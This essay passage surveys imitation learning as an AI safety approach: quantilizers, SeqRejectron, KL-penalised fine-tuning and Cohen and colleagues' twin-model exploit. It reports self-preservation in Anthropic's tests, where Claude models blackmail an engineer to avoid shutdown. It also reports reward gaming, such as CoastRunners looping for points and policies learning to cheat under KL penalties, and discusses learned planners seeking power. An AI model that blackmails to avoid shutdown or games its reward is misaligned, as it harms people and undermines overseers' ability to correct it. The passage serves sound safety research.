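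Penalties like ChauffeurNet's can directly discourage faults that the experts demonstrate. They work where engineers can define the fault in terms the system can measure, such as an overlap between two boxes. A penalty for crossing a stop line without stopping would be easy to write, but inconsiderate driving is hard to define in this way, and that difficulty is why people turned to imitation.

For language models, the class-exercise control suggests an easier measure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added an explicit instruction to produce the bad behaviour during training, then left it out when using the model. The bad behaviour spread less, presumably because the instruction already accounted for it. Developers can write such an instruction only if they know which fault is in the data.

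Intervention data supply the recoveries that careful experts never show. A supervisor takes over when the learner goes wrong, and the correction joins the training set, as in the training of π*0.6. But this works only if the supervisor notices the mistake in time to act. NHTSA notes that some FSD cars moved into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene. Interventions also don't correct faults the supervisor shares. A driver who rolls through stop signs has no reason to take over from a car that does the same.

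### Stopping in unfamiliar territory

A learner that can't know what the expert would do might at least stop or hand over control. Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well, but it can only help if it recognises the problem. NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in such conditions, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the inquiry moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

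Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give a method with a guarantee. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in a familiar environment, say on dry roads, and state-only recordings of the same expert in a new one, say in snow. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when the expert is deterministic:

1. Keep every policy in the learner's class that matches all the recorded actions on dry roads.
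2. Pick any one of these to do the driving.
3. Use the snow recordings to choose a small committee of the other policies, called validators, that tend to disagree with the driving policy there.
4. Drive for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the class contains the expert's policy, that policy survives step 1. If the committee included it, the learner would always stop before first deviating from the expert. Nobody knows which policy is the expert's, so the committee has to stop the learner at least as early as the expert's policy would.

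A small committee can do this because of a symmetry. If 20 validators and one stand-in for the expert are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to object, so the stand-in objects before all the others with probability at most 1/21. A theorem from game theory then shows that some random way of choosing committees does about as well against every policy in the pool, including the real expert's. The committee's size depends on the tolerated failure rate, not on the length of the run.

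With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small term for inexact computation, Goel and colleagues prove that

share of familiar runs that stop ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the new environment ≤ C × [η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n]

Here m and n are the numbers of recordings from the familiar and new environments, C is the largest total cost of a run, and η is a tolerance that the user chooses. Z is roughly the number of validators times the logarithm of the number of policies. For a million policies, δ = 5% and η = 0.1, the method uses up to seven committees of 20, and Z is about 1,950. With 100,000 recordings of each kind, the learner stops in at most 3.9% of familiar runs, and its extra cost in the new environment is at most 22% of C. With 1,000 of each, both bounds are too loose to guarantee anything. If the user adjusts η to the amount of data, halving both bounds takes roughly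 four times as many recordings.

The requirements grow when the assumptions weaken. If the expert is stochastic, two policies can differ slightly at every step, so the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Reducing both errors to ε can then require at least on the order of 1/ε³ labelled recordings, and the proven upper bound grows like 1/ε⁵ in some cases. If the policy class doesn't contain the expert, and its best policy departs from the expert in 1% of runs, the error bound can't fall below about 10%, ignoring constants.

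Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander. The learner trained without wind, then had to land in wind after a stronger initial push. With 30 recordings from each environment, three validators and a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over in the familiar conditions and reliably did so in the new ones. To keep the computation manageable, they chose the validators by a rule of thumb that the theorem doesn't cover.

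The basic guarantee counts harm only until the learner stops, so a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway can satisfy it. Another version has the expert take over at that point and counts harm over the whole run. This limits how often the learner can hand over the car too late for the expert to prevent harm, but it requires a capable person to be available immediately. Neither version generally limits how often the learner stops in the new environment, so a car that refuses to move in snow would meet the safety requirement.

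The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it offers no guarantee in types of weather missing from the recordings. It uses disagreement among the validators, which are plausible copies of the expert, as the sign of danger. If the expert rolled through every stop sign in the recordings, all the validators learned to do the same, so none of them will flag that behavior.

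## Is a system that imitates people safer than one that pursues a reward?

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained by reinforcement learning maximised its score by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting one boost instead of finishing the race. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists this among several cases of systems that exploited a badly chosen reward. An exact imitator of human players would not have this problem, because it would do only what they do, about as often as they do it, and would gain nothing from a high score they never pursued.

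In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes the appeal of a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system won't plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) extends the argument to human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let everyone else die. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes the system towards good imitation.

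When readers discussed Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one objected that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we have no evidence that people would decline to. Another replied that most people stop wanting more wealth long before that point, and that a good imitator would too. The objector doubted this, but still expected imitators to be safe because they probably won't have such power. That is much less reassuring than an imitator that doesn't want total control, since it depends on the system's limits and not on its motives. The objection seems right, because the demonstrations don't cover this situation and nobody can collect the missing ones.

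### Choosing among the better human actions

An imitator is also limited by the people it copies. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, gives up some of the safety of imitation for better performance. It ranks human-like actions by a reward function and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. With q = 0.01, an engineer could approximate this by having an imitator propose 10,000 actions, keeping the 100 that score highest, and choosing one of those at random.

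If D(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the imitator

This bound holds for any cost that is never negative, including one the designers didn't anticipate. With q = 0.01, the expected cost rises at most 100-fold. If human-like actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. If they cause one in 100 decisions, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. The quantilizer could then cause a disaster on every decision, because a flawed reward might rank exactly the disastrous 1% of actions at the top. A system that maximises the reward has no comparable limit, since it takes the top-scoring action even if a person would almost never choose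 it.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, mentions two weaknesses. One arises when the system makes repeated decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes two choices can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely, which matters if only the combination is harmful. Ranking whole plans instead keeps the factor at 100, but there are far more plans than single actions to search.

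The other weakness appears when ordinary actions have large good and bad effects that the reward leaves out. If these effects average 50 points of benefit and 50 of harm, they cancel out for the imitator. In the worst case, the quantilizer raises the harm to 5,000 points and eliminates the benefit.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A car that had to reach a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, and a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the reward was the ordinary score, which players could inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including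 pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the protection in these tests seems to have come from staying close to the demonstrations, and the ranking added little.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

The quantilizer's bound also multiplies the imitator's own mistakes. If a learned imitator gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something its demonstrator would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 1% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that underestimates such probabilities on purpose. At each step it does the following:

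1. Update the probability of each candidate model of the demonstrator, using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. Keep the most probable models. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

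For example, one plausible model of a driver might give a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of driving on, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it brakes by itself 60% of the time, drives on by itself 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30%. It never takes an action by itself if any plausible model gives that action zero probability.

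The guarantee has several parts. Let w be the probability that the learner gives to the demonstrator's true policy before it has seen any data. The true policy then stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, the requests for help must become rarer. This holds even if the environment never restarts, whereas most theory of imitation assumes that the learner can start again after a failure.

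The bounds are discouragingly loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy stays in the set with probability at least 99%, but the bound allows the imitator to ask for help at every one of its first 4.8 quadrillion steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With the same numbers and a run of 1,000 steps, that bound is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator starts with about seven million zeros after the decimal point. The true policy also has up to a 1% chance of dropping out of the set. Reducing α lowers that chance but loosens the other bounds.

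The method did much better in a toy test, where the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Most steps involved no client, so this is about 4% of the actual requests.

The theorems assume that the true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, and that someone can choose a suitable α without knowing w. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Even if these assumptions hold, the demonstrator must be available throughout, and the method, like SeqRejectron, cannot detect faults common to all the candidate models.

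### When the copy is inexact

Christiano objects to copycats mainly because people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. If the robot always knocks them over, it matches the person in 5% of paired trials. If it stacks them slowly 95% of the time and knocks them over otherwise, it matches in only 0.25%. A discriminator like the one in GAIL would also push the robot towards failing, because it could recognise every slow success as the robot's.

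The user wants a slow success, which the person never demonstrated. If an engineer adjusts the objective to get one, the objective is no longer pure imitation, and the engineer can no longer promise that the robot will never do anything its user wouldn't do. Christiano considers maximising some measure of success a sensible fallback, though it brings back some of the problems that imitation was meant to avoid.

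Exact imitation can also do harm, because people lie, lose their tempers and take bribes. A salesperson who misleads one customer in 1,000 does limited damage, but a perfect copy that talks to a million customers a day misleads 1,000 of them. A trick that works on one copy is likely to work on all of them, whereas different salespeople have different weaknesses. Copies may also work faster than anyone can check, and in situations their demonstrators never faced. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case good imitations of them wouldn't be safe either.

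### Could an imitator acquire goals of its own?

People plan, so a learner that predicts their decisions well may have to learn something like planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that the learner's planning probably won't match theirs exactly. For instance, a person might plan a few months ahead, while the learner infers a planner with no time limit, which is simpler to describe. Gathering power or resisting interference could be useful to such a planner, whatever its goal. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and grants that small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless.

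Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all its data. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like the behaviour of a planner that would seize the world's resources to make sure it finishes a task. If the learner starts with the wrong planner and a small change would improve its predictions, training should find that change.

This is a good answer for any situation the recordings cover. It is weaker when two planners would behave alike in every recorded situation and differ only in a new one, because training on the recordings then doesn't favor the human version. Krueger's worry still applies in that case, although nobody has shown that a real network would learn the dangerous planner.

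A more elaborate worry, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, is that part of the network might pursue its own goal and imitate people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, predicting people doesn't require that part to know or care that it will later be deployed. Second, some other part must already be computing what a person would do, so during training the part with its own goal would only have to approve that answer every time. A constant could do the same, so training should put that part's parameters to better use. They say the second reason isn't conclusive. Both reasons assume that the network is trained purely to predict.

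### Adding a reward after imitation

When a language model goes on from imitation to reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty, like the one used in Minecraft, to keep the new policy π close to the imitative one, called the base. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − λ × D(π‖base)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

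base(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where r(y) is its reward. The base therefore still matters, because a response with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a neural network hardly ever gives a response exactly zero probability.

Suppose the base cheats on a task once in a million attempts, and cheating earns one point more than honest work. With λ = 0.1, the policy multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and cheats 2.2% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it cheats 99.8% of the time. This factor grows exponentially with the extra reward from cheating, while a quantilizer's factor of 1/q is fixed in advance. Real training may also behave differently from the formula because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, many algorithms only approximate this objective.

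*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) found a deeper problem, which is that the penalty keeps the policy close to a model of the trusted person and not necessarily to the person. If the person never presses a certain button but the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to pressing it, a policy that matches the model incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

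Their main theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every computable model of the person and favours those with short programs. Each such model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward. If describing the event and the reward adds 20 bits to the program, the twin starts out at least about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) as probable as the original. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until then.

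After the event, a reinforcement learner can adopt the twin's behaviour for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about 20 bits. If the developers allow an average of 0.1 bits per action, the total allowance reaches 20 bits after 200 actions. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow.

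Real networks are not ideal learners of this kind, but Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model against the predictions of Mixtral, an open model, and found that it exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. In theory, the imitator that asks for help would make a safer base, because it gives no probability to an action that at least one plausible model of the person excludes. No version of it is yet practical to run at this scale.

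This fits with the view of two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, that pure imitators are probably safe. A pure imitator would act like the twin about one time in a million, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward and makes it common. Cohen and Hutter limit their safety argument to imitation and consider capable long-term planners trained on rewards a serious danger. If a language model is trained first by imitation and then on rewards, their argument covers the model after the first stage but not the finished system.

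### Which demonstrations of good conduct generalise

Developers also use imitation to teach good conduct directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In their tests, the model had a fictional job, a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

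| Examples used for fine-tuning | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action in a situation much like the test, but copying those actions helped only a little, and adding the reasons for them helped far more. To get the reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the examples, then removed the instructions before training.

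Training on situations like the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Training on the advice examples did better on those audits, even though the examples never showed an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the researchers skipped the final step in preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for it, misconduct in the tests rose from about 1% to 19%. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did.

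As with emergent misalignment, the examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came largely from imitation. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar job the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model imitating such stories can't take over the world, because no human author knows how to write a plan that would work. They may be right, but such a model could still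 blackmail someone, because any novelist can write a threat that would work.

The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and fiction about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour kept improving during that training. But the rewards in that experiment favoured harmless behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the reward encourages it.
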